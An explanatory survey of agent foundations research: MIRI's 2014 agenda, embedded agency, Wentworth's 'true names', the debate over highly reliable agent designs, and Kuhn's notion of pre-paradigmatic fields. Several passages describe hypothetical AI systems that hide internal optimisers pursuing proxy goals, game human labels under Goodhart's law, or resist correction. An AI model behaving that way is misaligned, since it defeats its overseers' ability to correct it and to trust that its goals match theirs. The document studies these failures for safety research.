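# Agent foundations: a research programme for AI safety without a settled paradigm

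## What agent foundations is and where it came from

Agent foundations is a branch of research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Its researchers try to define exactly what agents, goals, beliefs and optimisation are, mostly using mathematics and philosophy. They hope this will let engineers understand powerful AI systems before having to trust them. The field grew out of a non-profit in Berkeley, California, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which named the field and parted ways with its own agent foundations team in 2024. Researchers in the field share a set of problems but no settled definition of an agent, so they often call it pre-paradigmatic, a term that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn.

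A typical question in the field is how to tell whether a trained AI system contains an optimiser, meaning a part that searches for ways to bring about some result. Engineers train a neural network by adjusting a very large set of numbers until its outputs score well, without choosing the procedure that produces those outputs. A network that finds its way through every maze in training may have stored a route for each one. Or it may contain a search that compares possible paths and picks one ending at the green square, where the exit always was in training. Nobody could tell which by watching the network in training. If the exit is then moved away from the green square, a network with the search will navigate competently to the wrong place.

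An inspector who could find the search inside the network would have some warning, but would first need a definition of search, and there is no agreed one. Alex Altair (2023), in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, lists the question of what counts as a search among his open problems and suggests that an answer could help with safety evaluations of real systems.

### The basic vocabulary

In Altair's informal account, optimisation happens when something steers a system into a smaller region of its possible states. For example, few of the possible positions on a chessboard are wins for White, but a good chess program playing White keeps reaching one of them.

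An agent is, provisionally, a system that people can usefully describe as pursuing a goal in the light of beliefs. The textbook version is more exact. Take a delivery robot with a choice of two routes. Its designers write down its goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome: 10 for a parcel that arrives on time, 4 for a late one, 0 for a lost one. The robot's beliefs are probabilities. On the main road it expects to be on time with probability 0.5 and late with probability 0.5. On the short cut it expects to be on time with probability 0.8 and to lose the parcel with probability 0.2. The expected utility of an action *a* is the utility of each outcome *o* multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes:

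EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The main road comes to 7 and the short cut to 8, so an ideal agent takes the short cut. The probabilities come from the robot's world-model, its account of how its surroundings work and how its actions change them.

A trained neural network has no labelled place where its utility function sits, if it has one at all. Altair therefore writes that an agent does "something like maximizing a utility function", and he uses the same qualifier for the agent's world-model and for the boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Much of the field's work goes into defining these three ideas precisely.

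In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Alignment research is the attempt to find out how to build such a system.

### The agenda of 2014

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to bring about smarter-than-human machines as fast as possible. He assumed that more intelligent machines would be more moral. He later concluded that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to the alignment problem. From 2013 its main work was mathematical research on that problem.

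In December 2014, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* introduced Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein's paper, then called *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, along with six supporting papers, one for each main topic. MIRI did not add "Agent Foundations" to the title until July 2016, because it was planning a second agenda, on advanced machine learning, and wanted readers to be able to tell the two apart.

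Soares and Fallenstein began with three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues its goals, specifying goals worth pursuing, and ensuring that the agent cooperates when its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes. They thought testing alone could never justify enough confidence in such an agent, so they called for a formal understanding of the problem first. Most of their open questions fall under the first challenge, where they identified four topics.

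The first of the four is realistic world-models. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an idealised learner that receives one bit from its environment at each turn and has to predict the next. His learner stands outside the environment it studies. Soares and Fallenstein asked what the learning problem looks like for an agent that is part of its environment and computed by it. They also raised a puzzle about goals. Suppose an agent is told to produce as much diamond as possible, and diamond is defined by the arrangement of its atoms. If the agent's world-model describes quantum physics, nothing in it is labelled "atom", so it is unclear which parts of the model count as diamond.

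Their second topic is decision theory. A deterministic program will take exactly one action, but to choose well it must consider what would happen if it took the others. Soares and Fallenstein used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. If a program plays against an exact copy of itself, the copy is bound to make the same move, but standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends betrayal.

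Logical uncertainty is the uncertainty of a reasoner who has all the facts but too little time to work out what they imply. For example, someone may know exactly how a complicated machine drops a ball into one of two chutes and still be unsure where the ball will come out, because tracing the mechanism takes too long. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this uncertainty because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

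The last of the four is Vingean reflection, the problem of how an agent can justifiably trust a successor more intelligent than itself. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The agent cannot predict everything the successor will do, because then the successor would not be more intelligent. It could instead argue that the successor reasons as it does and that its own reasoning is sound, but Kurt Gödel's results limit what a formal system can prove about its own consistency.

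The remaining two challenges each supplied one main topic. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by its operators. Value learning is the task of getting a system to learn what people want from examples. As an example of how value learning could go wrong, Soares and Fallenstein suggested that a system trained on many observations of happy humans, all labelled "good", might build simple animatronic figures that imitate happiness.

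### Embedded agency

Four years later, two MIRI researchers, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (2018), described what most of these problems had in common. *Embedded Agents*, the first part of their illustrated series, introduces two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the screen and presses the buttons, and he can treat the game as a function that turns button presses into pictures. His mind is large enough to hold every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold an accurate and detailed model of it. She is made of the same material as everything around her, so she can change herself, for better or worse, and the world may contain copies of her.

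The textbook model of an agent treats outcomes as a function of actions that come from outside the world. It fails for Emmy because her choice is itself a fact about the world she is reasoning about.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI already provides a good theory of Alexei. AIXI is a mathematical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its observations. It gives an environment whose program has length ℓ the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so that simpler environments count for more, and it takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in all computable environments. But it is uncomputable, so no computer could run it, and it could never be an object in any of the environments it considers. Demski and Garrabrant wanted to understand Emmy as well as Hutter's theory lets them understand Alexei.

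The paper version of the series, *Embedded Agency* (2019), sorts the difficulties into four heavily overlapping areas. The first is decision theory, carried over from 2014, which the paper now illustrates with a very small example. An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the ten, the probability that it takes the five is zero. The usual formula for what would follow if it took the five, P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A), then gives 0/0.

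The problem is worse when the agent works with proofs instead of probabilities. Suppose the agent searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". It takes the five if it finds a proof in which *x* is larger than *y*, and otherwise takes the ten. One such sentence is "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If a proof of it existed, the agent would find it and take the five. The first half of the sentence would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the sentence would therefore make it true, and the agent can prove this about itself. Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 showing that whenever a system can prove "a proof of this sentence would make it true", it can prove the sentence itself. So the proof exists, and an agent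 with enough time to search always takes the five dollars.

The second area, embedded world-models, covers both the world-model problems and the logical uncertainty of 2014. Bayesian reasoning starts with a list of possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with observation. If an agent is too small to describe the true world, that world cannot be on its list, and many of the theoretical guarantees no longer hold.

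In robust delegation, an agent designs a more intelligent successor to pursue its goals. The designer decides everything about the successor beforehand but may have very little control over it afterwards. Vingean reflection, value learning and corrigibility are all part of this problem.

Subsystem alignment had no heading of its own in 2014. An agent that sets out to save the world might create a part of itself that only tries to make money, and that part's plans might wreck the whole. It might also create such a part by accident. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a search through a rich enough space of possible solutions may find one that is itself searching for something. Training a neural network is such a search, so the question about hidden optimisers is practical as well as philosophical.

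### The end of MIRI's team, and the field since

From 2017 MIRI shifted its focus from agent foundations to a more engineering-heavy line of research, which Soares judged at the end of 2020 to have largely failed. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its first priority. In its newsletter of 14 June, MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected such work to yield significant results in time. The leadership had considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it under MIRI's legal umbrella as an independent group with restricted funding, but decided against both. MIRI called this "parting ways". Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the team and that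 he had been out of a job for a little over a month.

By then, the name "agent foundations" no longer referred only to MIRI's work. In the narrow sense it means the 2014 agenda and the questions of *Embedded Agency*. In the broad sense it means any formal or conceptual work on what agency is. Altair's programme concentrates on defining optimisation and agents. He leaves out decision theory and game theory, which he calls core topics of the field, partly because MIRI had already covered them comparatively well. His programme therefore omits a good part of the subject in the narrow sense, though it is central to the subject in the broad sense. Now that MIRI's team is gone, no single institution's agenda can define the term, and the broad sense describes the field better.

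Even so, people define its scope differently. Arb Research, which publishes a yearly review of technical AI safety, defines agent foundations broadly enough to include work on abstractions and concepts, but its 2025 edition lists separately two programmes that others would include. One is John Wentworth and David Lorell's work on how systems form concepts and how to translate between one system's concepts and another's, which bears directly on the diamond puzzle. The other is Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and the AI systems people would want, and that defines what it means for two agents to be aligned. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page, which collects the forum's posts on the subject, includes her work.

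The same page shows roughly who was active in 2025 and early 2026. Altair was running fellowships under the name Dovetail. Demski was still writing about Löb's theorem, and Cole Wyeth was extending AIXI to agents with general utility functions. Organisers announced two agent foundations meetings at Carnegie Mellon University, one for 2025 and one for 2026.

Researchers at universities and companies have done related work that uses less of MIRI's vocabulary. They describe agents with causal models, which are diagrams whose arrows show what influences what, and look for the features that distinguish an agent from other parts of the diagram. Zac Kenton of Google DeepMind presented one such proposal, *Discovering Agents*, on LessWrong in 2022.

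## How a theory of agents is supposed to make AI safer

Agent foundations researchers expect their work to make AI safer indirectly. They would first define loosely used words such as "goal" and "search" exactly. They could then use those definitions to prove theorems about how different kinds of system behave. Engineers could turn the theorems into design rules or into tests for finished systems.

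In the maze example, if someone had defined search exactly, a mathematician might prove that a network below a certain size can solve a large enough range of mazes only by searching, because it has no room to store all the routes. An engineer whose network was that small and solved that range of mazes would know that it contained a search, and could find out what the search was looking for before anyone used the network.

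### The results theorists hope for

Altair's group, Dovetail, has made two bets on this route. The first, described in *Our research agenda*, is that many parts of the arguments that powerful AI threatens humanity's survival could become mathematical theorems. So far these arguments are conceptual, and many machine learning engineers don't accept them. A theorem comes with its assumptions written out, so an engineer who disliked the conclusion would have to say which assumption was false.

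In *How theory can help AI safety*, Dovetail gives an example of a missing result. If an AI comes close to maximising a utility function that is an imperfect version of what people value, how good or bad is the future likely to be in the long run? Many researchers' beliefs about the danger of AI rest on their answer, and Dovetail says that nobody has a theorem to support one.

The second bet is that whether a system is safe depends largely on general features of its architecture, such as how strongly it optimises, whether it optimises only within a limited domain, and how close it comes to the design of an ideal agent. Dovetail is also betting that mathematics is an efficient way to understand these features, though other researchers try out their definitions on trained networks. And it is betting that people can apply the results to the AI systems they build.

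The results would not have to be very exact. Dovetail doubts that agent foundations will let anyone calculate a safe design the way Newton could calculate a projectile's path from his theory. It expects results more like those programmers use to compare algorithms. If one algorithm takes about *n*² steps to process *n* items and another takes about *n*³, a thousand items take the first about a million steps and the second about a billion. A programmer can reject the slower one without working out how many seconds it would take. For AI, Dovetail hopes to prove, for instance, that the probability of some type of outcome shrinks exponentially, or that a certain training method has a nonzero chance of producing a corrigible system.

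A chance above zero could still be one in a billion. Dovetail imagines that further work would add assumptions until the theorem gave a minimum probability, then turn the theorem into advice on writing the training code. Most of the practical value would come from that work.

Engineers can also learn from theory what not to attempt. Meteorologists can combine chaos theory with observations of the weather to calculate how fast the error in a forecast grows, which gives them a strong reason not to try to predict the weather a month ahead. Dovetail's other examples are Einstein's equation for mass and energy, Turing's universal computer, and Shannon's theory of information. All of these theories worked, so they don't show how often a theory in its early stages turns out to be useful.

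Even a good theorem would be several stages from a product. Researchers would have to combine the theory with experiments to model real systems, as engineers do when they measure the friction that an idealised equation leaves out. Engineers would then have to track the differences between the model and the actual machine, and make sure that none was large enough to matter. After that, they would have to test the machine in ways that stayed safe even if it had faults. A problem at any stage could send them back to an earlier one.

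### The rocket analogy

Much of the field's work looks remote from any AI system that anyone would build. Yudkowsky explained why in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a fictional dialogue on MIRI's website. It is set in a world where people have aeroplanes and are thinking about rockets, but have never discovered Newton's laws or calculus. Alfonso assumes that a pilot can get to the Moon by pointing the rocket's nose at it and steering. Beth, who works at a research institute, thinks this will fail. She is studying how an ideal cannon would have to fire a cannonball for it to circle a perfectly round, airless Earth for ever, and Alfonso objects that nobody is going to travel to the Moon by cannon.

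Beth agrees, but she thinks that anyone who knew how to get to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so she is alarmed that nobody can solve it. She works on cannons because people already have good mathematics for them, whereas in her world nobody can prove anything about a real rocket in real wind. With a simple, exact problem, one researcher can claim that a design will do something and another can show that it won't. Designs for complicated real rockets are too vague for that, and their inventors answer every objection by saying that their own rocket won't do that.

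The cannonball stands for one of MIRI's problems, how an agent can trust a successor it builds. Yudkowsky was also answering people who thought MIRI wanted mathematical certainty. Beth says no proof will make her feel sure where a rocket will end up. She thinks the chance of reaching the Moon is currently about zero, but that if engineers had a rocket that would provably get there in a vacuum, they could add steering jets and might get there in reality.

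Researchers call this work "deconfusion", meaning research that lets people think about a topic without contradicting themselves. In *Deconfusion*, Dovetail says that people in the field have strong intuitions that certain mathematical objects should be definable, but have not yet managed to define them. They tend to think that reliable applications will have to wait for those definitions.

The dialogue shows why a sensible person might study cannonballs, but it is weaker evidence that AI is in the same position, because its readers already know that Newton was right. Newton's mechanics also wasn't enough to reach the Moon. According to *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, written at the AI safety company Conjecture, the theory of spacecraft trajectories only really developed from the 1930s, and there were many other problems to solve. Beth can also see her target, the Moon, whereas AI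 researchers have no agreed description of the human values they would be aiming for.

### True names

Another argument for exact definitions is that rough ones fail under strong optimisation. John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) illustrates this with a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners first rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, so it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. They then rewarded total weight, and it made nails like lumps of steel. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which states that a stand-in for what people want stops being a good one when they optimise hard for it.

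Wentworth applies the law to a simple plan for making AI safe, in which people label outcomes as good or bad and developers train an AI to bring about the good ones. People will label some bad outcomes as good, so the training will also reward things that only look good. The AI may also learn a target that merely coincided with the labels during training, like the green square in the maze. Neither problem is very serious while the AI is weak, since most things that look good are good. But a powerful optimiser might produce a world that looked wonderful to the labellers but had nothing good in it.

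Wentworth doesn't think every definition has to fail like this. Suppose engineers are building a secure device and worry that a spy could learn its secrets from the radio signals it gives off. They design it so that the radio signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. A clever spy may still extract information using more advanced statistics. If the engineers had instead made sure that the two had zero mutual information, the spy could not have learned anything about the signals inside from the radio signal, whatever statistics they used.

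A small example shows the difference. Let the secret be a number *X*, which is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the device leak the signal *Y* = *X*². The correlation of *X* and *Y* is zero whenever their covariance is zero, and the covariance is

E[*XY*] − E[*X*] × E[*Y*]

where E stands for the average. Here *XY* is *X*³, which is also −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its average is 0. The average of *X* is 0 as well. The covariance is therefore exactly zero, and the device passes the correlation test. Yet a spy who picks up a 0 knows that the secret is 0, and a spy who picks up a 1 knows that it isn't.

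Mutual information measures how much learning *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. Before the spy hears anything, *X* has three equally likely values, so the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. One time in three the signal is 0 and no uncertainty remains. Two times in three the signal is 1, and *X* could still be −1 or 1, which is one bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is about 0.667 bits, so the mutual information is 1.585 − 0.667, or about 0.918 bits. If the mutual information were zero, the spy could learn nothing about *X* from the signal, because no calculation on *Y* can yield more information about *X* than *Y* contains.

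Wentworth calls a mathematical formulation a "true name" if it is so robust that people can optimise hard for it and still get what they meant. He wants the true name of human values, or of a substitute such as corrigibility. He also wants the true names of "optimiser" and "goal", so that engineers could inspect trained systems for hidden optimisers.

Readers of the post asked why a search for human values should lead to abstract questions about agents. Wentworth answered with the sentence "Alice and Bob both want an apple". One way to make "want" exact is to say that each of them has a utility function. In the standard theory, the inputs to that function are variables in the person's world-model, so someone has to explain what makes a variable in Alice's head correspond to an actual apple. Even a basic statement about what people want therefore depends on a theory of agents and world-models.

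He also explained how to recognise a true name. Physicists can measure force by how far it stretches a spring, but that alone is no reason to expect the measure to work in new situations. They trust the concept of force largely because experiments keep confirming that force equals mass times acceleration. Concepts linked in this way support one another, so researchers have to look for several at once.

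One reader objected that engineers can never achieve zero mutual information in a physical device, or confirm it if they did. If two fair coins are tossed three times each, both may come up heads, heads, tails. Anyone who calculated the mutual information from those tosses alone would get 0.92 bits, even though the coins are independent. Wentworth replied that small errors are harmless as long as they stay small everywhere. If a stand-in never differs from the true value by more than ε, the option that scores best on the stand-in is worth at most 2ε less than the best option. For example, if the error is at most 1 and the best option is worth 100, the chosen option is worth at least 98. Goodhart's law causes harm when a stand-in that was accurate in familiar situations becomes wildly inaccurate in new ones.

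This seems right about approximation, but the radio example has another weakness. The designers may never have thought of some other channel, such as the device's vibrations, and zero mutual information in the radio signal doesn't stop information from passing through that channel. An exact definition protects them only against underestimating a channel they know about.

Wentworth concedes that people sometimes succeed without true names. Competitive markets and reputation solved the problem of useless nails long before anyone had a robust mathematical theory of either, and the one-time pad, a type of cipher, was intuitively secure before anyone could prove it. Developers might likewise stumble on a way to align AI. But people also repeatedly got markets and ciphers wrong by accident, often disastrously, and he fears that with AI nobody would notice the mistake until it was too late.

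His example establishes that true names exist for some concepts. It doesn't establish that "goal" or "human values" is one of them.

### Whether agency has a compact theory

MIRI's attempt to give AI a mathematical basis is also called "highly reliable agent designs", or HRAD. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, call it one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. Daniel Dewey explained his doubts about it in a 2017 post, and others took up the argument. When Issa Rice (2020) summarised the main public debates in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, it wasn't clear what the disagreement was about. Rice therefore described several possible worlds, each with a case for doing the work, the objections to that case, and the points that would decide whether to do it.

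Much of the argument is about an assumption that sceptics call "realism about rationality", which they describe as the view that intelligence is more like momentum in physics than fitness in biology. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but they have no simple equation for an organism's fitness, because it depends on the whole organism and its surroundings. Sceptics think intelligence is more like fitness, since human minds, animal minds and neural networks are all messy.

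The further a theory is from its application, the more precise it needs to be. Engineers can build a search engine out of logic gates, with many layers in between, because each layer does almost exactly what the next one needs. They can't stack imprecise theories in this way, but an imprecise theory can still support conclusions that are a short step away. For example, a doctor can conclude from natural selection that overusing antibiotics will make them less effective, because resistant bacteria survive and multiply. Sceptics think agent foundations is so far from present-day machine learning that only a very precise theory could connect the two, so they would rather study machine learning systems directly. They argue that a scientist who wants to know how antidepressants work should look at what happens when an animal takes one, rather than start with a theory of evolutionary fitness.

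Defenders reply that a messy subject can still have a powerful theory. Nobody can write down an equation for an animal's fitness, but biologists have used the theory of evolution to develop kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. Defenders also compare AI safety to computer security. A security engineer doesn't usually need an exact model of the attackers, but does need an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true.

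The comparison with security is the stronger of the two, because it explains how an imprecise theory could still justify a lot of confidence. But the assumptions have to be true of the system that someone actually builds, and a theory of ideal agents may be of little use for understanding that system. Initial doubt is reasonable, since most everyday concepts have no exact definition, though the sceptic who coined the phrase "realism about rationality" later came to hold a view very close to it.

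### Whether the theory would fit neural networks

In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy recalls that MIRI was looking for a mathematical theory of safe AI before the deep learning revolution started. Its researchers could not have known that the most powerful systems would be large trained networks.

Some people doubt that such systems will be agents in the relevant sense. *Future foundation models are unlikely to cleanly conform to the agent archetype* argues this about foundation models, the large networks that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses. Its author thinks that the ability to think is largely separable from having a will, and would prefer a field called "foundations of intelligent systems". Companies now sell these models as "agents" that carry out tasks by themselves. That makes agency harder to dismiss as a subject, but it doesn't show that the network contains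 anything like a utility function.

Proving things about a trained network is also very hard. For example, a network that recognises handwritten digits in small grey images carries out a huge number of rounded calculations in sequence. The rounding makes it difficult to prove even how much the network's answer can change when a single pixel changes by the smallest possible amount.

A computer stores the brightness of each pixel as a number from 0 to 255, written with eight binary digits. Changing the last binary digit can turn 126 into 127 or 128 into 129, but it can never turn 127 into 128. So if the network begins by making every pixel up to 127 black and every other pixel white, changing the last binary digit of any pixel has no effect on the output, whatever the rest of the network does. The digits in the images would still be legible, so the network would probably lose little accuracy.

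The last digit of a pixel doesn't matter for safety, and the trick works only because the answer is exactly zero. But theorists could take the same approach to harder questions by asking engineers to build networks that make proofs easier, instead of trying to prove things about networks optimised only for performance. Developers would have to be willing to use those designs even if others performed better.

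A proof would still apply only to the machine the mathematicians described. For example, a proof about a program normally assumes that memory keeps what the program puts there, but attackers can change what is in memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring parts of it, a technique called Rowhammer. Theorists accept that their results can only be as good as their assumptions, but argue that written assumptions are at least easier to check than guesswork.

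### Whether there is enough time

The theory also has to be developed before the systems it is supposed to make safe. By 2024 Yudkowsky and Soares, the sponsors of MIRI's team, no longer expected that to happen. Their judgement carries some weight because they had strong reasons to want the work to succeed.

More money and researchers might not solve the problem. One insight often has to come before anyone can look for the next, so a large team can't simply divide up the work. It is also hard to estimate how much work remains. The people in Yudkowsky's story could not have known whether they were four years or twenty years from inventing calculus.

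Some researchers continue this work even though time may be short. The LessWrong collection includes an April 2025 post by Vladimir Nesov, *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*. Some hope that AI systems will themselves speed up the theory. Others agree that there is probably too little time, but work as if there will be enough because they expect AI built without a theory to go very badly. They think that if there isn't enough time, nothing else they could have done would have helped much.

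That reasoning is sound only for someone who thinks the alternatives are very unlikely to work. A researcher who thinks more practical safety work has a fair chance of success should give the lack of time much more weight, and would probably do better to join that work. So the objection that time is short is partly a disagreement about how dangerous AI would be without a theory of agents, which is one of the questions Dovetail hopes to settle with a theorem.

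## Why the field is called pre-paradigmatic

Agent foundations researchers call their field pre-paradigmatic, which Dovetail explains as having no generally accepted concepts, theories or methods. The term comes from Thomas Kuhn, who described what research looks like before a field has a paradigm and how the first one arrives. Agent foundations fits some parts of his account better than others.

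### What Kuhn meant

Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), used "paradigm" so loosely that a sympathetic reader counted at least twenty-two senses. The central sense is a past achievement, such as Newton's mechanics, that a group of scientists accepts as the basis for its work. According to the chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, the achievement must be impressive enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches, and must leave them plenty of problems to solve.

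In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn described four things that members of a mature field share. They have formulas that nobody in the group disputes, such as *f* = *ma* (force equals mass times acceleration), models, such as the picture of gas molecules as tiny billiard balls, and values, such as the rule that predictions should be accurate. They also share exemplars, solved problems that students work through and later imitate.

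Kuhn thought exemplars were the part of his account that readers understood least. Physics students often report that they read a chapter, followed all of it, and then couldn't do the problems at the end. They knew the law, *F* = *ma*, but couldn't yet see a new situation as a case of it. For a falling stone, the force is the stone's weight, *mg*, so the law becomes *mg* = *ma*. For a pendulum at an angle θ, only part of the weight pulls the bob along its path, so the force is −*mg* sin θ. For a pair of weights on connected springs, the law becomes two equations. By working through such cases, students learn what physicists mean by "force".

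Kuhn's main example of research without a paradigm is the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century, when there were almost as many theories as important experimenters. One group took attraction and the electricity produced by rubbing as the basic phenomena, and treated repulsion as a kind of mechanical bounce. Another treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic. Neither could explain much about conduction. A third group started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid running through conductors, but had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion.

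Most early researchers of electricity read one another's work, but they kept having to argue about fundamentals and couldn't tell which facts mattered. Kuhn notes that almost none of the early accounts mention that chaff is attracted to a rubbed glass rod and then bounces off again. The effect looked mechanical, so writers left it out.

The fluid school won. Some of its members tried to bottle the fluid, which led to the Leyden jar, a device for storing electric charge. At least two people invented it independently in the early 1740s. Franklin's explanation of how the jar worked was the best argument for his theory, although he never fully explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Electricians could then stop defending their starting points and work on more detailed problems. Franklin reported that Nollet, the leading electrician on the Continent, lived to be the last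 member of his own school except for one pupil.

### Five approaches to one robot

Agent foundations, in the broad sense, also has schools. Five of them would start their analysis of the delivery robot in the textbook example at different points. The robot's expected utility was 7 for the main road and 8 for the short cut.

Researchers in MIRI's tradition of logic and decision theory would suppose that the robot can read its own program, and would ask how it can sensibly consider the road its program will not choose. They work with programs and proofs, often ignore limits on computing time, and look for very simple cases in which standard reasoning fails, such as the agent that always takes the five-dollar bill.

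Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda studies agents that must learn about their environment, such as a delivery robot that doesn't yet know the roads. Her basic measure is regret, the reward that the best policy would have earned with full knowledge minus the reward the learner earns. If the robot takes the main road for 30 of its first 1,000 deliveries before settling on the short cut, and loses 1 unit of expected utility each time, its regret is 30, or 0.03 per delivery. In a typical theorem, average regret shrinks towards zero in every environment of some large class. The class has to exclude certain traps, because no learner can guarantee low regret if a single wrong turn might destroy it.

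Kosoy also wants such theorems to hold when the true world is too complicated to be on the learner's list of hypotheses. With Alexander Appel she developed infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility in the worst case the set allows. Suppose the robot knows only that the short cut loses between 10 and 40 per cent of parcels. At worst, 60 per cent arrive on time, each worth 10, which gives an expected utility of 6. The main road still gives 7, so the robot can reasonably choose it without knowing the short cut's exact risk.

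John Wentworth and David Lorell would ask why anyone describes the situation in terms of a parcel. A parcel is a huge number of atoms, yet the sender, the robot and the customer all track roughly the same few facts about it, such as where it is and whether it is intact. Wentworth and Lorell study which summaries of a complicated system keep the information that matters elsewhere, and when two observers will form summaries that they can translate into each other's terms.

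Researchers who use causal models would draw a diagram with an arrow from the robot's route to the parcel's arrival, and another from the parcel's arrival to the robot's utility. They could then change the short cut so that every parcel taken that way is lost, let the robot adapt, and see whether it switches roads. If it switches because the results of its actions have changed, that is evidence that the diagram should show the robot as an agent.

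Active inference comes from neuroscience, where Karl Friston and his colleagues developed it as a theory of the brain. The theory says that a living thing acts to keep its sensations close to what it expects, by reducing a quantity called free energy. Free energy is never smaller than the improbability of what the living thing senses (measured as −log of the probability). Goals are therefore a kind of expectation. The usual way to turn a utility *U* into an expectation is to make each outcome's probability proportional to *e*<sup>*U*</sup>. If a parcel that is on time, late or lost has a utility of 10, 4 or 0, a delivery robot "expects" to be on time with a probability of about 0.997.

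When such a robot plans, it adds the information it expects to gain from each road to that road's score. Before this addition, the short cut scores 1 unit higher. The robot takes the main road if it expects to gain over 1 unit (about 1.44 bits) more information there than on the short cut. A textbook agent making its last delivery would take the short cut because it would have no use for the information.

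| Approach | Basic objects | Usual method | What counts as a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI-style logic and decision theory | Programs, proofs, and agents that reason about their own code | Find a simple case where standard reasoning fails, then look for a rule that avoids the failure | A theorem about an ideal reasoner |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Policies, environments, and sets of probability distributions | Extend the mathematics of machine learning to harder environments | A limit on regret across a whole class of environments |
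| Wentworth and Lorell's work on abstraction | Variables, and summaries of the information they share | Prove when different observers' summaries will match | A theorem that tolerates small errors, and in time a check on trained networks |
| Causal models of agents | Diagrams of decisions, outcomes and utilities | Change one part of a system and see what else changes | A rule for finding agents, or for reading their incentives off a diagram |
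| Active inference | Expectations, sensations and actions | Build a model, simulate it, and compare it with behaviour | A model that reproduces behaviour from one general principle |

### Shared problems, separate results

These groups have more in common than a table suggests. Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* lists questions that people in the field regard as unavoidable, including what it means for a part of the world to optimise, and how an agent can model a world bigger than itself. The second question comes up in almost every approach. MIRI's researchers answer it with a theory of logical uncertainty, Kosoy with sets of probabilities, Wentworth and Lorell with summaries, and Friston's followers with beliefs simple enough for a brain to compute.

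They also share some tools. Both abstraction research and active inference use the "Markov blanket", a set of variables that separates one part of a system from the rest. Someone who knows the values of these variables learns nothing more about the inside by looking outside. In active inference, the blanket is the agent's own boundary, made up of its senses and its means of acting. In abstraction research, Wentworth allows a blanket around any part of the world, whether or not it contains an agent.

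Results are much harder to share, because a theorem about textbook agents can't be assumed to hold in active inference. If the robot is a textbook agent, doubling all its utilities doesn't change its choice, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. In active inference, doubling them also doubles the short cut's lead, so the main road has to offer twice as much extra information to make up for it.

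Causal models and MIRI's decision theory conflict more directly. To work out what would happen if an agent acted differently, a causal modeller cuts the arrows leading into the agent's decision and sets the decision directly. Causal reasoning therefore recommends betraying one's own copy in the prisoner's dilemma, the result that Soares and Fallenstein objected to. A modeller can add arrows from the shared program to both moves, but then needs a theory of when two systems count as running the same program.

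Some of the approaches might complement each other. For example, a causal diagram takes its variables as given, and research on abstraction is partly an attempt to explain where good variables come from. But no approach has yet produced a result that researchers using other approaches could build on, as electricians from other schools could with Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar.

The field therefore shows most of Kuhn's signs of a pre-paradigmatic field. Its rival schools have different starting points and disagree about whether paradoxes, learning algorithms, trained networks or animals are the best evidence. Its meetings and fellowships are only weak evidence that it has a paradigm. Kuhn associated specialist societies and journals with a field's first paradigm, but warned that people had since come to value them for their prestige.

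It isn't quite accurate to say the field has no paradigm, because Kuhn decided in his postscript that the schools of an immature science have paradigms too. When a field matures, it gains a paradigm that identifies hard puzzles, gives clues to their solution, and nearly guarantees that a clever researcher will succeed. The schools in agent foundations already have their own exemplars. Newcomers to MIRI's approach learn the five-and-ten problem, and newcomers to active inference learn how a simulated rat explores a T-shaped maze. Mastering one of these does little to prepare someone for the other.

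The five groups could share a paradigm without agreeing on what an agent is. A common set of tools for solving problems about agents might be enough. In the early nineteenth century, chemists shared the laws of constant and multiple proportions, and the combining weights that went with them, while still arguing, sometimes fiercely, about whether atoms existed.

### Whether a mathematical field can have a paradigm

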